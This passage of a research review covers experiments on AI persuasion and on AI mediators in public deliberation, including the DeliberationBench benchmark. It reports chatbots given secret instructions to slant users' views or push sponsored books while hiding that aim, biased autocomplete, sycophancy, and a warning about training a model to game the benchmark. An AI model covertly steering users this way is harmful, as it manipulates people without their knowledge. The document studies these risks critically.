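The effect of the remarks may also have faded quickly. Among people who had discussed a relevant topic in the 24 hours before the final survey, the intent-to-treat effect was 0.10 SD. This evidence is tentative, because the researchers hadn't planned the analysis and people chose what to discuss.

A company could make its assistant argue harder or raise the topic more often, but then more users would notice. Even the restrained version made people slightly less willing to recommend the assistant or keep using it (0.11 SD each), although they trusted it as much as the control group did and used it about as often.

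### When the topic is certain to come up

Velez and colleagues had already run a smaller test on the same platform, in which they paid people to discuss social media with the assistant. For half of the participants, the assistant had secret instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, not to mention harms unless asked, and to steer web searches toward favourable sources. For the other half, its instructions were to give a balanced account.

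The slanted assistant moved opinion by 0.168 SD, about five times the covert effect on UBI. The difference was still 0.101 SD three weeks later, but had almost disappeared by about nine weeks. In a test that was not preregistered, people who had used the slanted version were also less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful.

The social media test is probably the better guide to what a biased AI mediator could do, though this is an inference because nobody in either experiment was deliberating with other people. Political topics seldom come up in everyday use. On this platform, immigration accounted for 0.3% of conversations and the 2026 midterm elections for about 0.7%. On a deliberation platform, close to 100% of participants would discuss the chosen topic, and nobody would find it odd for the mediator to talk about it at length, so low exposure would offer almost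 no protection.

If opinions on a proposal followed a bell curve and half of the participants supported it, moving everyone 0.034 SD in its favour would raise support to about 51%. Moving everyone 0.168 SD would raise it to about 57%, turning a tie into a clear recommendation.

Deliberation could make the effect smaller or larger than this. Opponents in the group might supply the facts that a biased mediator left out, which nobody did in the social media test. But a mediator that drafts the group's statement can slant the text even if private opinions don't change. An organiser might also struggle to tell deliberate bias from the unintended steering that seems to have occurred in the charity experiment.

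### Do survey experiments overstate the danger?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments, which pay people to have a persuasive conversation, likely overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies. Their argument is convincing for everyday chatbots, because a single hidden change to an assistant's instructions had very little effect, even with an issue chosen to make persuasion easy and extra features meant to strengthen it.

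But the study tested only one low-profile issue on one system for eight weeks. The researchers expect covert persuasion to do even worse on polarized issues, where views are firmer, which is plausible but untested. They didn't train the models to be more persuasive or feed them slanted sources, and a determined company could do both. A company could also push a general left-wing or right-wing line across many subjects. That would give it far more chances to persuade people, but it would also give outsiders more chances to spot the pattern. And people use commercial chatbots for years, so effects could build up slowly. The flat weekly results are some evidence against this, but most participants read so few arguments that there was little to accumulate.

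Some people will also ask a chatbot directly for political advice, so it won't have to wait for a chance to persuade them. Such requests are still rare. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026. If that share grows, everyday use will look more like the survey experiments.

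### Slanted assistants that people don't notice

An AI can also covertly influence people through the words it suggests as they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant influenced both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

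Several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, ran two follow-up experiments with a total of 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) describes them in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In one, people wrote about standardized testing in schools while an autocomplete tool suggested phrases in favour of it. They ended up nearly half a point more favourable to testing, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. Reading the same arguments as a list had less effect. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Most people thought the suggestions were balanced and denied that the tool had influenced them.

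This matters for platforms such as Sway, where an AI suggests how to reword a message. Slanted suggestions could affect the sender as well as the reader.

People are somewhat better at noticing a slanted chatbot, but noticing may not protect them. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans talk to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without telling them which. When asked to divide a city's budget, Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot moved nearly 6% of the budget away from education and gave almost as much extra to veterans. Of the participants who talked to a slanted chatbot, 54% recognised the bias, and the researchers found no sign that the chatbot influenced these people less. The sample was too small to rule out a difference, and the people who spotted the bias may have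 differed from the rest in other ways.

The evidence is mixed on whether a chatbot shifts people's views when it has no instructions to persuade. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that voters moved 3.5 percentage points toward a model's position when it steered the discussion, but they found no detectable effect when the same models conversed naturally. However, the neutral chatbot in Fisher and colleagues' experiment unexpectedly moved people from both parties in a liberal direction on issues that liberals usually support.

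Shopping provides the clearest evidence on how much a persuader loses by hiding its aim. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep and secretly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Among people using an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one. Among those using a chatbot instructed to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% did, and fewer than a quarter of them noticed any bias.

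When the chatbot also had instructions to hide what it was doing, only 14.6% noticed, but the share choosing a sponsored book fell to 40.7%. Chance alone would produce about 20%, so hiding the aim roughly halved the effect. As with UBI, making the persuasion harder to detect also made it weaker. The share was still about twice what chance would produce, because everyone had come to the chatbot to choose a book.

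### When warnings help

In the second writing experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people beforehand that the suggestions were biased and told others afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift. "Sponsored" labels and an advance warning didn't clearly help the book buyers either.

Warnings have worked better in conversations about politics. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) gave 1,500 UK adults the same persuasive chatbot but varied what they told them about it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short general warning on 3,208 Americans across two studies. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told some of their 2,144 participants that ChatGPT was trained on sources skewed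 toward the opposing party.

| What people learned | Change in the AI's effect |
|---|---|
| They were talking to an AI (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | No meaningful change (12.6 points without the label, 13.1 with it) |
| The chatbot's aim and its actual instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Halved, to 6.3 points |
| Chatbots can have instructions to persuade, and may be selective (Orchinik and Rand) | About half as large |
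| ChatGPT was biased against their party (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | 28% smaller |
| Which books were sponsored (Salvi and colleagues) | 55.5% chose one instead of 61.2%, which could be chance |
| The writing suggestions were biased (Dolan) | No reduction |

The label on its own probably failed because 98% to 99% of people knew they were talking to an AI even without it. Yet the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to disclose this since August 2026. People seem to need to know the chatbot's purpose, although a fairly vague warning may be enough. Orchinik and Rand found that also telling people which way the chatbot would argue made no detectable difference.

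It is harder to explain why open disclosure left DebunkBot's effect largely intact. Orchinik and Rand suggest that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs than on political attitudes. But DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot also corrected beliefs that most economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves, and a warning still weakened its effect. Perhaps the warning's mention of a rival party made the difference, since people who read it argued back more. Warnings may do little to reduce autocomplete's influence because the biased words become part of the person's own essay, so there is no opponent to argue with.

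Warnings can also keep people from correcting mistaken beliefs. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, 34.4% of participants who saw no warning completely abandoned their misconception, compared with 22.1% of those who read the stronger warning about bias. An organiser who warns people about an accurate mediator could leave them less well informed.

The operator of a covertly persuasive chatbot is best placed to warn users of its specific aim but wants to hide that aim. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures of purpose should be binding and open to audit, since the operator could otherwise publish a misleading one.

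## Chatbots that take the other side or ask questions

The hidden persuaders each promoted a conclusion. Other researchers have built chatbots to make people less extreme or less hostile to their opponents, whichever side they start on.

Studies need to measure extremity and hostility separately, because two people can move closer on gun control and still despise each other. Researchers call this hostility affective polarization. They often measure it by asking people to rate how warmly they feel toward each side from 0 to 100, then subtracting one rating from the other.

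### Questions about a person's own argument

The least intrusive of these chatbots uses a language model to hold a "Socratic dialogue". It asks people to spell out and examine the arguments for their view, but gives no answers or opinions of its own. The chatbot runs on deliberation.io, an open-source consultation platform that Pei, Enríquez and colleagues (2025) describe in *DELIBERATION.IO*. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which helped build the platform, announced in July 2025 that Washington, D.C. would be the first US city to use it.

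*Beyond argumentation*, a working paper, reports two preregistered experiments on the platform with 5,000 people in total. The first was about whether people with mental illnesses should be allowed to buy guns. Some participants had a Socratic dialogue with an AI. According to the trial's registration, *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes* (Braley, 2025), others wrote a paragraph supporting their view, talked to an AI about their emotions, had an AI correct their grammar, or just waited. The Socratic dialogue moderated extreme positions more than the writing task or either of the other AI tasks did.

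The second experiment compared the dialogue with grammar correction on abortion, handgun regulation and voter ID requirements. People with extreme positions moderated them, donated more across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments. The effect was largest on abortion, where the two parties had initially agreed most. People's views on issues they had not discussed barely changed, and only some of the effects lasted a month.

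Because the groups were random, regression to the mean can't explain these results. But the people whose views moderated were mainly those who had started with low confidence, took their cues from political leaders and rarely talked to people from the other party. Someone can choose the end of a scale without being sure of the answer, so an extreme belief isn't necessarily entrenched. The dialogue seems to work best on extreme views that people hold with little confidence.

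A chatbot with no opinion can also steer a group. Suppose 80 people put themselves at −5 on the platform's scale from −5 to +5, and 20 put themselves at +5. If the chatbot moves everyone one point toward the middle, the average shifts toward the minority, from −3.0 to −2.4, even though the chatbot treated everyone equally.

### Defending your own view or the opposite one

Teachers often make students argue for a position they reject, and earlier classroom studies found that this reduces polarization. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) expected the same with a chatbot. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization*, they had 469 US Democrats and Republicans argue with GPT-5.1 about an issue such as postal voting or oil drilling, typically for about 16 minutes. Some defended their own view against the chatbot, and others argued against their own view while the chatbot defended it. Another 58 people wrote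 an essay for one side or the other.

Instead, people who defended their own view moved further toward the opposing position than people who argued against their own view (d = 0.20, or a fifth of an SD). The gap between their ratings of people on their own side and on the other side also shrank more (d = 0.21). Both effects are small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had defended their own view would have moved further only about 56% of the time.

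The next table compares the chatbot with the essay.

| Task | Opinion: shift toward the other side | Feelings: smaller gap between the sides | Understanding the other side's perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defending own view | 0.43 SD more with the chatbot | 0.33 SD more, which could be chance | 0.74 SD more |
| Arguing against own view | No clear difference | No clear difference | 0.53 SD less |

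Zhu and colleagues suggest that when people argued against their own view, the chatbot's knowledgeable and eloquent defense of it discouraged them from reconsidering. People who write an essay against their own view don't encounter such a defense. Also, about 17% of those told to argue against their own view failed to do so, which probably weakened the results for that group.

Two weeks later, participants returned to discuss a different issue. Those who had defended their own view no longer showed a smaller gap in feelings, although the questions now concerned different opponents. Those who had argued against their own view had become slightly more inclined to consider other people's perspectives in general, but neither group clearly improved on this measure over the whole study.

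Zhu and colleagues therefore warn against a simple verdict for or against AI. The better task may depend on whether the aim is a quick softening or a slower change in how people think, and the evidence for the slower change is exploratory. A third of participants did not return, and the essay group was too small to be a reliable baseline. Defending one's own view against the chatbot also lowered support for democratic norms by 0.35 SD compared with writing the essay. That result is hard to interpret because 44% of people started at the top of the scale and could only go down.

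### A friendly opponent

Whether the chatbot in that study was combative or collaborative made no clear difference to people defending their own view. Hruschka and Appel (2026) found that an opponent's manner affected people's feelings but not their opinions. *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* reports two experiments, one with 508 US partisans and one with 527 people who matched the US population on age, gender, race and ethnicity. The issues were aid to Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy. A chatbot, clearly labelled as an AI, argued against each person on the issue where their view was most extreme.

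One version of the opposing chatbot was blunt, while another acknowledged the person's points, hedged its own claims and asked questions. A control group chatted about firefighters. Compared with the control chat, the blunt version made views less extreme by 0.28 standard deviations and the other by 0.27. This result depends on pooling the two experiments, since the first alone showed no significant effect on opinions.

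The listening and blunt versions moderated opinions about equally, but only the listening version improved feelings toward people who disagreed. Compared with the firefighter chat, it raised warmth toward them by 0.23 SD and ratings of their character, such as how mean or intelligent they were, by 0.31 SD. Its advantage in warmth over the blunt version was larger, at 0.55 SD, so the blunt version apparently made people colder toward their opponents.

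Hruschka and Appel took these measurements straight after the chat. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, reports that effects on opinion can last at least a month. A chatbot argued for moderate views on support for Ukraine in a trial with 811 Americans, and on immigration in a second trial with 838. In the second trial, paid human persuaders and a fixed text worked about as well as the chatbot. People may not need a conversation to become more moderate, although some measures of feelings toward opponents improved only with the chatbot.

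### An opponent who agrees

In real political conversations, a speaker's party usually predicts their position, so it is hard to tell which of the two affects the listener. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*. They asked 1,983 US Democrats and Republicans to choose an issue and state their view. GPT-4.1 then spoke as a member of the participant's own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them for up to four exchanges.

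On average, people had rated their own party at 74 for warmth and the other party at 27, a gap of about 47 points. The table shows how each conversation changed people's answers, in points out of 100, compared with talking to a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them.

| Chatbot | Gap in warmth | Warmth toward own party | Warmth toward other party | Perceived distance between the parties on the issue |
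|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 | −2.3 | No clear change | −4.6 |
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 | −1.0 | +4.3 | −9.6 |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.0 | No clear change | +2.3 | No clear change |

The first and third rows show almost the same fall in the gap, for different reasons. People who met a dissenter from their own party mostly cooled toward that party, which does little to benefit their opponents. People who met an opponent who agreed with them warmed toward the other side. Even those who met an opponent who disagreed warmed somewhat, but this effect disappeared when Kim and colleagues looked only at people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position.

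None of the conversations changed how extreme people's own opinions were. After at least four weeks, the effects on feelings had disappeared. People who had met a dissenter from their own party still saw that party as about 4 points further from their own position, the only clear difference that remained.

People also enjoyed these conversations less than the one with an agreeable member of their own party, and trusted AI less afterward. Kim and colleagues doubt that people with entrenched views of their opponents would seek out such a chatbot.

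### Gaps, surprise and feeling heard

The idea behind Socratic questioning is that people who have to explain a view may notice gaps in their reasoning and become less sure of it. The evidence is mixed. Pei and colleagues report that the dialogue led to more thoughtful arguments. *Beyond argumentation* analysed the transcripts and concluded that people moderated because they considered other perspectives, not because their arguments improved.

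Both findings could be true, since the dialogue could improve arguments without that being why people change their positions. The thoughtfulness score that Pei and colleagues present also counts diversity, which may overlap with considering other perspectives. If noticing gaps were the main cause, we might expect confident people to move the most, because they would have the most to discover, but it was the less confident who moved.

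Kim and colleagues propose surprise as the mechanism, and their results give it some support. Disagreement from one's own party cut the gap in warmth by 3.1 points, and agreement from the other party cut it by 5.3. If party and position had independent effects, disagreement from the other party should have cut the gap by about 8.4 points, but it cut it by 3.0. The effect therefore depends on the combination of party and position, as we would expect if surprise matters.

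However, only 54% of those who met a dissenter from their own party noticed that the chatbot mostly disagreed with them, perhaps because it was so polite. Surprise also can't be the full explanation, because the blunt and listening chatbots took the same positions but affected feelings differently.

The evidence for feeling heard is stronger, because Hruschka and Appel randomly assigned the chatbot's manner. People who talked to the listening version also became more willing to admit the limits of their knowledge. In Argyle and colleagues' study of gun-control chats, AI rewordings likewise increased respect between opponents but didn't shift opinions. It is less clear how the chatbot's listening produces its effects. In the second experiment, a sense of shared warmth with the AI statistically accounted for part of the improvement in people's ratings of their opponents' character, but not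 clearly for the change in warmth toward those opponents.

Opinions and feelings seem to respond to different things. The chatbots that changed opinions either argued against people or made them think about other perspectives, while feelings depended more on how the chatbot behaved and whom it claimed to represent. Zhu and colleagues estimate that changes of opinion could account for only 15% of the extra improvement in feelings among people who defended their own view.

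### Is a partisan chatbot deceptive?

Participants in all these conversations knew they were talking to a machine, but some were misled in other ways. Zhu and colleagues told people that the purpose was to collect data to train AI, and revealed the real purpose only afterwards. This common practice in psychology kept people from giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. A public service that did the same would be persuading people covertly.

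A chatbot that speaks for a party raises a different problem, because people can mistake what it says for evidence about the party's real members. Kim and colleagues chose the chatbot's position at random, so whether a "Republican" chatbot agreed with a Democrat did not depend on what most Republicans thought. Its agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's beliefs about Republicans. Yet people who talked to a chatbot from the other party that agreed with them came to see that party as 11 points closer to their own position.

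Some participants may have become more accurate by luck, since people often overestimate how extreme the other party is. But the study measured how far away people thought the other party was, not whether they were right. On average, participants rated the surprising chatbots below the midpoint for how accurately they represented their party. The harm is small in a research study, and the design separated party from position well. But a deliberation platform that used the same method would give people made-up evidence about each other.

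Showing people real opinions may have the same effect without deceiving anyone. Another deliberation.io module, Face of the Crowd, shows people how other participants answered. Pei and colleagues report that, in a randomised experiment on using the military against peaceful protest, the module increased agreement across party lines that such protest should be protected. A chatbot could likewise quote real members of the other party who agree with the user, as long as it also said how common their view was.

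In *Can AI Teach Dialogue Skills*, a white paper from the Constructive Dialogue Institute, Carlson (2026) considers AI riskier as a conversation partner than as a coach or mediator, because that role constrains it least.

### Does goodwill toward a machine carry over to people?

Some of the effect of a chatbot that listens carries over to people, at least by participants' own account. Hruschka and Appel found that the listening version made participants more willing than the blunt version did to talk to a human who disagreed with them (0.29 SD). The effect on their willingness to talk to the same AI again was more than four times as large (1.35 SD).

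Behaviour carried over less. People who talked to the listening chatbot picked up its manner and acknowledged its points more, but they were no more receptive than other participants when the researchers then asked them to reply to someone else's opinion on a different topic. The donations in *Beyond argumentation* are more encouraging, because giving across party lines costs money, but that chatbot asked questions rather than playing an opponent.

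Talking to a patient chatbot may also prepare people poorly for a human who interrupts, gets angry or refuses to listen. None of these experiments had people talk to a real opponent afterwards. In the guided-reflection experiment by Li and colleagues, people did go on to a group discussion, and most of the chatbot's small effects on empathy had disappeared by the end.

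## DeliberationBench: comparing an AI's influence with that of citizens' deliberation

If a chatbot changes someone's view on taxes or immigration, there may be no correct answer to judge the change against. One alternative is to compare it with how ordinary citizens' views change when they study the issue and discuss it under fair conditions. The political scientist James Fishkin developed a method for holding such discussions, the Deliberative Poll, in the 1980s, and organisers have since run more than 150 of them.

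### How a Deliberative Poll works

Organisers recruit a random sample of the public and survey them before giving them a briefing. The briefing sets out the best arguments for and against each proposal, and an advisory committee with differing views has checked it for balance. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups, where moderators bring up arguments from both sides and keep their own opinions hidden. Each group also agrees on questions to put to a panel of experts who disagree with one another. At the end, everyone privately answers the same survey. Unlike users of the Habermas Machine, participants never have to settle on a shared statement, so they feel less pressure to go along with the group.

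In September 2019, America in One Room brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compared them with 844 people who answered the same surveys without deliberating. Participants rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour), and 26 of these sharply divided Democrats from Republicans at the start. The party averages moved closer together on 22 of the 26. The table gives four examples, with rounded averages.

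| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 | 3.8 → 2.3 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.9 → 1.8 | 7.5 → 5.7 | 5.7 → 3.9 |
| Fund a savings bond for every newborn | 6.8 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 1.4 | 4.1 → 2.2 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 | 4.6 → 5.0 |

The parties rarely just moved toward each other. For example, both turned against cutting refugee numbers and against the newborn bonds, with Republicans moving further on refugees and Democrats moving further on the bonds.

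People who started at 0 or 10 became more moderate on all 26 proposals. Regression to the mean would produce some of this, as with Sway, but the two extremes moved closer together significantly more than in the control group. Each party's warmth toward the other rose by 13 or 14 points out of 100, compared with about 4 points for the most effective of Kim and colleagues' partisan chatbots.

Discussion seems to have been essential. In earlier Deliberative Polls that tested the parts of the process separately, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. Fishkin and colleagues also cite the backfire effect as a reason not to rely on information alone, but that reason looks weak now that researchers have mostly failed to reproduce the effect.

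### Did the changes last?

Participants' changes of opinion mostly did not last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed the participants and the control group again ten months later. Participants had moved much of the way back to their original positions on the 26 divisive proposals, and their overall change no longer clearly differed from the control group's.

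The researchers argue that this doesn't undermine the poll's main purpose of finding out what the public thinks just after considering an issue properly. It is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to end a long-running dispute. Participants went home to the same friends and media, in the middle of a bitter election campaign.

The difference in voting intentions lasted longer. A year after the event, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28 points, compared with 4 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening", because participants followed the campaign more closely and knew more about politics. But in their analysis, changes in policy views over the weekend accounted for only about 2 percentage points of the extra support for Biden, and they found no significant contribution from the other factors, which leaves most of the difference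 unexplained.

### When deliberation spreads opinions out

Deliberative Polls don't always bring opinions together. Goyal and colleagues analysed two online events run with Meta, one on virtual worlds in 2022 and one on generative AI in 2023. They measured disagreement by the variance, the square of the standard deviation.

| | 2022, deliberated | 2022, survey only | 2023, deliberated | 2023, survey only |
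|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Questions on which variance rose | 39% | 3% | 9% | 2% |

In 2022, opinions on a typical question converged less among people who deliberated than among those who simply answered the survey twice.

Deliberation softened extreme views only slightly. Goyal and colleagues measured softening by how strongly people's initial ratings predicted a move back toward the average. Unstable answers produce a positive score even without any softening, and random answers would score 0.71, so only the difference from the control group is informative. That difference was about 0.02 in 2022 and 0.05 in 2023.

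An analysis of transcripts from a third event, held with US colleges in 2021, found that opinion shifted further toward a proposal in groups whose members spoke more favourably about it, even among members who said nothing on the topic. The link was stronger when speakers supported their points with examples, but the novelty of their arguments made no detectable difference. These are correlations, and some people may have changed their minds while reading the briefing and then spoken accordingly.

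### Judging a chatbot by the same standard

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging a chatbot's influence by how closely the opinion changes it causes resemble those that a Deliberative Poll produces on the same questions. People who disagree about taxes could accept this standard without agreeing on which way a chatbot should move opinion, as long as they agree that a Deliberative Poll is a fair way for people to change their minds. It is arguably fair because participants learn about the issue, hear from people who disagree with them, and change their views for reasons they accept.

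In their blog post *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt object to a simpler standard, that a chatbot should not change people's opinions. They argue that this could reward a chatbot for keeping people from changing their minds even when they want to.

DeliberationBench used 65 proposals from four US Deliberative Polls held between 2019 and 2023. About half concerned how chatbots should behave, and the rest covered taxes, benefits, voting and energy. In the study, 4,088 Americans rated the proposals on one topic before and after talking to one of six AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, for about ten minutes on average, while the control group discussed travel. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone.

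Proposals that had gained support in the Deliberative Polls tended to gain it in the chatbot conversations too. This match was statistically significant for the questions about US policy (p = 0.02) and about chatbots (p = 0.01), and there was no sign of it in the control group. It also held within each party and within groups that started with different opinions. The p-values indicate that the match is unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't measure how close it is.

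The six models hardly differed in how they influenced opinion, even though users rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most measures, such as accuracy and enjoyment. However, only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences.

### People came together, but chatbot users did not

The polls and the chatbots had different effects on how divided people were. The table shows changes on the scale from 0 to 10.

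| | Deliberative Polls | Chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of opinion (SD) | −0.13 | +0.11 on US policy, +0.10 on chatbots |
| Gap between the parties' averages | −0.31 | +0.03 |

The study's most important result for people who have stayed divided for years is that a chatbot can apparently move average opinion in the same direction as a fair discussion without bringing opponents closer together.

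The evidence on the spread of opinion is fairly weak. Spread increased significantly after chatbot conversations, but the difference from the control group was not significant (p = 0.07). Part of the fall in spread in the polls may come from repeating the survey. In the 2023 Meta event, which supplied the questions about chatbots, variance fell by 5.8% among people who never deliberated. If ratings started with an SD of 3 points, that would lower the SD by about 0.09, which is most of the 0.13-point fall in the polls.

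The result for the party gap is stronger, although Hewitt and colleagues did not preregister that analysis. Repeating the survey probably doesn't explain the narrowing, since the control group's opinions barely changed in America in One Room. The gap also narrowed most where the parties began furthest apart. Six of the tax and benefit proposals in DeliberationBench were among the 26 that sharply divided the parties in 2019, and the gap on these fell by an average of 0.91 points.

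Still, nobody randomly assigned people to a Deliberative Poll or a chatbot. The two groups took part in different years, had different recruiters, and spent very different amounts of time on the task.

### Why might a chatbot leave people further apart?

The most obvious explanation is that ten minutes with a chatbot may be long enough to shift an average slightly but not to make someone reconsider their party's position. A fair comparison would give some people a weekend with a chatbot and the same briefing.

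Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested sycophancy's effect on the political opinions of 3,285 people. Chatbots instructed to agree made people's views more extreme and more certain, mainly by giving them one-sided facts. Chatbots that disagreed did the opposite, but people saw them as highly biased and preferred the agreeable ones.

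But the study also included a chatbot with no special instructions, like those in DeliberationBench. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that this chatbot did not significantly increase extremity. Sycophancy is therefore a plausible explanation but has little direct support.

A third possibility is that the conversations differed from one another. Members of a discussion group all hear the same arguments, whereas each chatbot user has a private conversation that depends on what they ask. Suppose opinions start with an SD of 3, and the conversations shift them up or down at random by amounts with an SD of 0.8. The new SD is √(3² + 0.8²), or about 3.1, which matches the observed increase without any flattery from the chatbots.

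We can't tell from the party gap which explanation is right, because flattery that raised the SD from 3.0 to 3.1 would widen a two-point gap by only about 0.07, which would be hard to detect in this experiment. Goyal and colleagues' measure of reordering might help, since random shifts would change the order of participants from least to most favourable, while flattery would mostly preserve it.

All these explanations concern chatbots in their default state. Chatbots designed to argue the other side have made people more moderate, so the result may not hold for every design.

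### Is a Deliberative Poll a fair standard?

People can agree on a procedure more easily before they know its results. In America in One Room, average opinion moved left on four of the five issue areas and right on the economy. A Republican who saw this might conclude that the event was biased and reject any chatbot that shifted opinion in the same directions. The moderators do not seem to have biased the event, since more than 90% of participants in each party strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group. But somebody had to choose the arguments and the experts, and Hewitt and colleagues accept that nobody can do this with complete neutrality.

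A different random sample might also have reached different conclusions. Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark assumes it would not. Running the same Deliberative Poll twice, with separate briefing teams, would test both this assumption and the influence of the briefing materials.

The polls go out of date too. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since 2019, which removed one of the topics that most divide the parties. The chatbot questions date from 2023, and people have learned a lot about chatbots since then. Where the facts have changed, a chatbot with newer information could rightly move people in a different direction from the poll. The researchers therefore recommend investigating each large mismatch instead of counting them all as failures.

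A correlation can also miss a consistent bias. If support for three left-wing proposals changed by +1, 0 and −1 points in a Deliberative Poll, a chatbot that changed it by +2, +1 and 0 would correlate perfectly with the poll, even though it moved people one point further left on every proposal. Anyone using the benchmark should check the size of the shifts as well as their pattern.

A chatbot could match the outcomes of citizens' deliberation perfectly while giving bad arguments or presenting only one side of an issue. Kroner Dale and colleagues therefore want developers to use the benchmark alongside tests of whether a model improves people's factual beliefs and represents different viewpoints fairly.

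This is also why it would be a mistake to train a model to match the polls, which Hewitt and colleagues warn against. The poll results are public, so a developer could train a chatbot to push users toward them with whatever arguments worked best. The chatbot would score well on the benchmark while steering people toward a conclusion chosen in advance. Kroner Dale and colleagues would treat a zero or negative correlation as a cause for concern, but they don't consider a perfect correlation ideal.

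### Can simulated people replace real ones?

Running a human experiment for every new model would be expensive, so Kroner Dale and colleagues plan to test most models on simulated users. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) gives reason for caution. It used language models to play 498 real participants in the survey for a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll about two nuclear reactors. The simulated citizens did not reproduce the real panel's starting opinions or how they changed.

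In another test by Jang and colleagues, simulated Koreans debated other policies in groups of six. Between 35% and 50% of them changed sides, and their exchanges looked like real deliberation. But with five of the six models tested, the groups' final split between the two sides was nearly the same on average when members could not see one another's arguments. Much of the apparent persuasion therefore didn't depend on what the others said.

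Kroner Dale and colleagues plan a simpler task, in which a simulated user talks to a single chatbot, and they intend to check the simulation against data from real people. However, they would run a new human experiment only when the simulation showed something unusual. If a new kind of persuasion worked on humans but not on simulated users, nobody would run the experiment that could reveal it.

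## How the neutrality of an AI mediator could be checked

An organiser using an AI mediator in a real dispute has to convince both sides that it is neutral, but "neutral" can mean at least three things. The first is equal treatment, which means that the mediator handles both sides the same way, for example by giving them the same space and effort. The second is equal approval, which means that both sides are equally satisfied with what it writes. The third is having no effect on the outcome, which means that people decide what they would have decided without it.

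A mediator can meet one of these standards and fail the other two. Suppose support for closing a town's high street to cars is at 50% and would stay there without a mediator. The table shows three invented mediators.

| What the mediator does | Equal treatment? | Approval among supporters / opponents | Support for closure afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives each side two arguments and 100 words | Yes | 75% / 45% | 56% |
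| Gives opponents more space because their case takes longer to explain | No | 65% / 65% | 54% |
| Adds arguments for whichever side is losing support | No | 45% / 70% | 50% |

A mediator that told everyone only that opinions differ might pass all three tests, with equally low approval from both sides, and be useless.

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) argues against defining neutrality as having no effect on the outcome, as does the DeliberationBench paper. A model trained to meet that standard would learn to stop people from changing their minds, if necessary by hiding good evidence or lying. The effect on the outcome is still worth measuring, because an unexplained shift shows an auditor where to look for bias.

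*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no system can be fully neutral, because a moderate view is itself a political position and staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. It proposes eight ways to approximate neutrality, but several don't suit a mediator. A mediator that writes one text for everybody can't refuse a political question or reflect each user's own politics back to them, as a chatbot can. It can still present all the reasonable views, respond in the same way whoever is speaking, and be open about its biases.

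### Neutral between people, not between claims

If the townspeople disagree about how much quiet streets matter compared with convenience, no fact will show that one side is right, so the mediator has no good reason to favour either. But they might also disagree about what share of shoppers arrive by car. If supporters of closure say 20%, opponents say 80%, and a reliable count found 22%, a mediator that wrote "about half" would be wrong, even though 50% is equally far from both sides' figures. The mediator can quote both groups fairly and politely without treating their figures as equally likely to be true.

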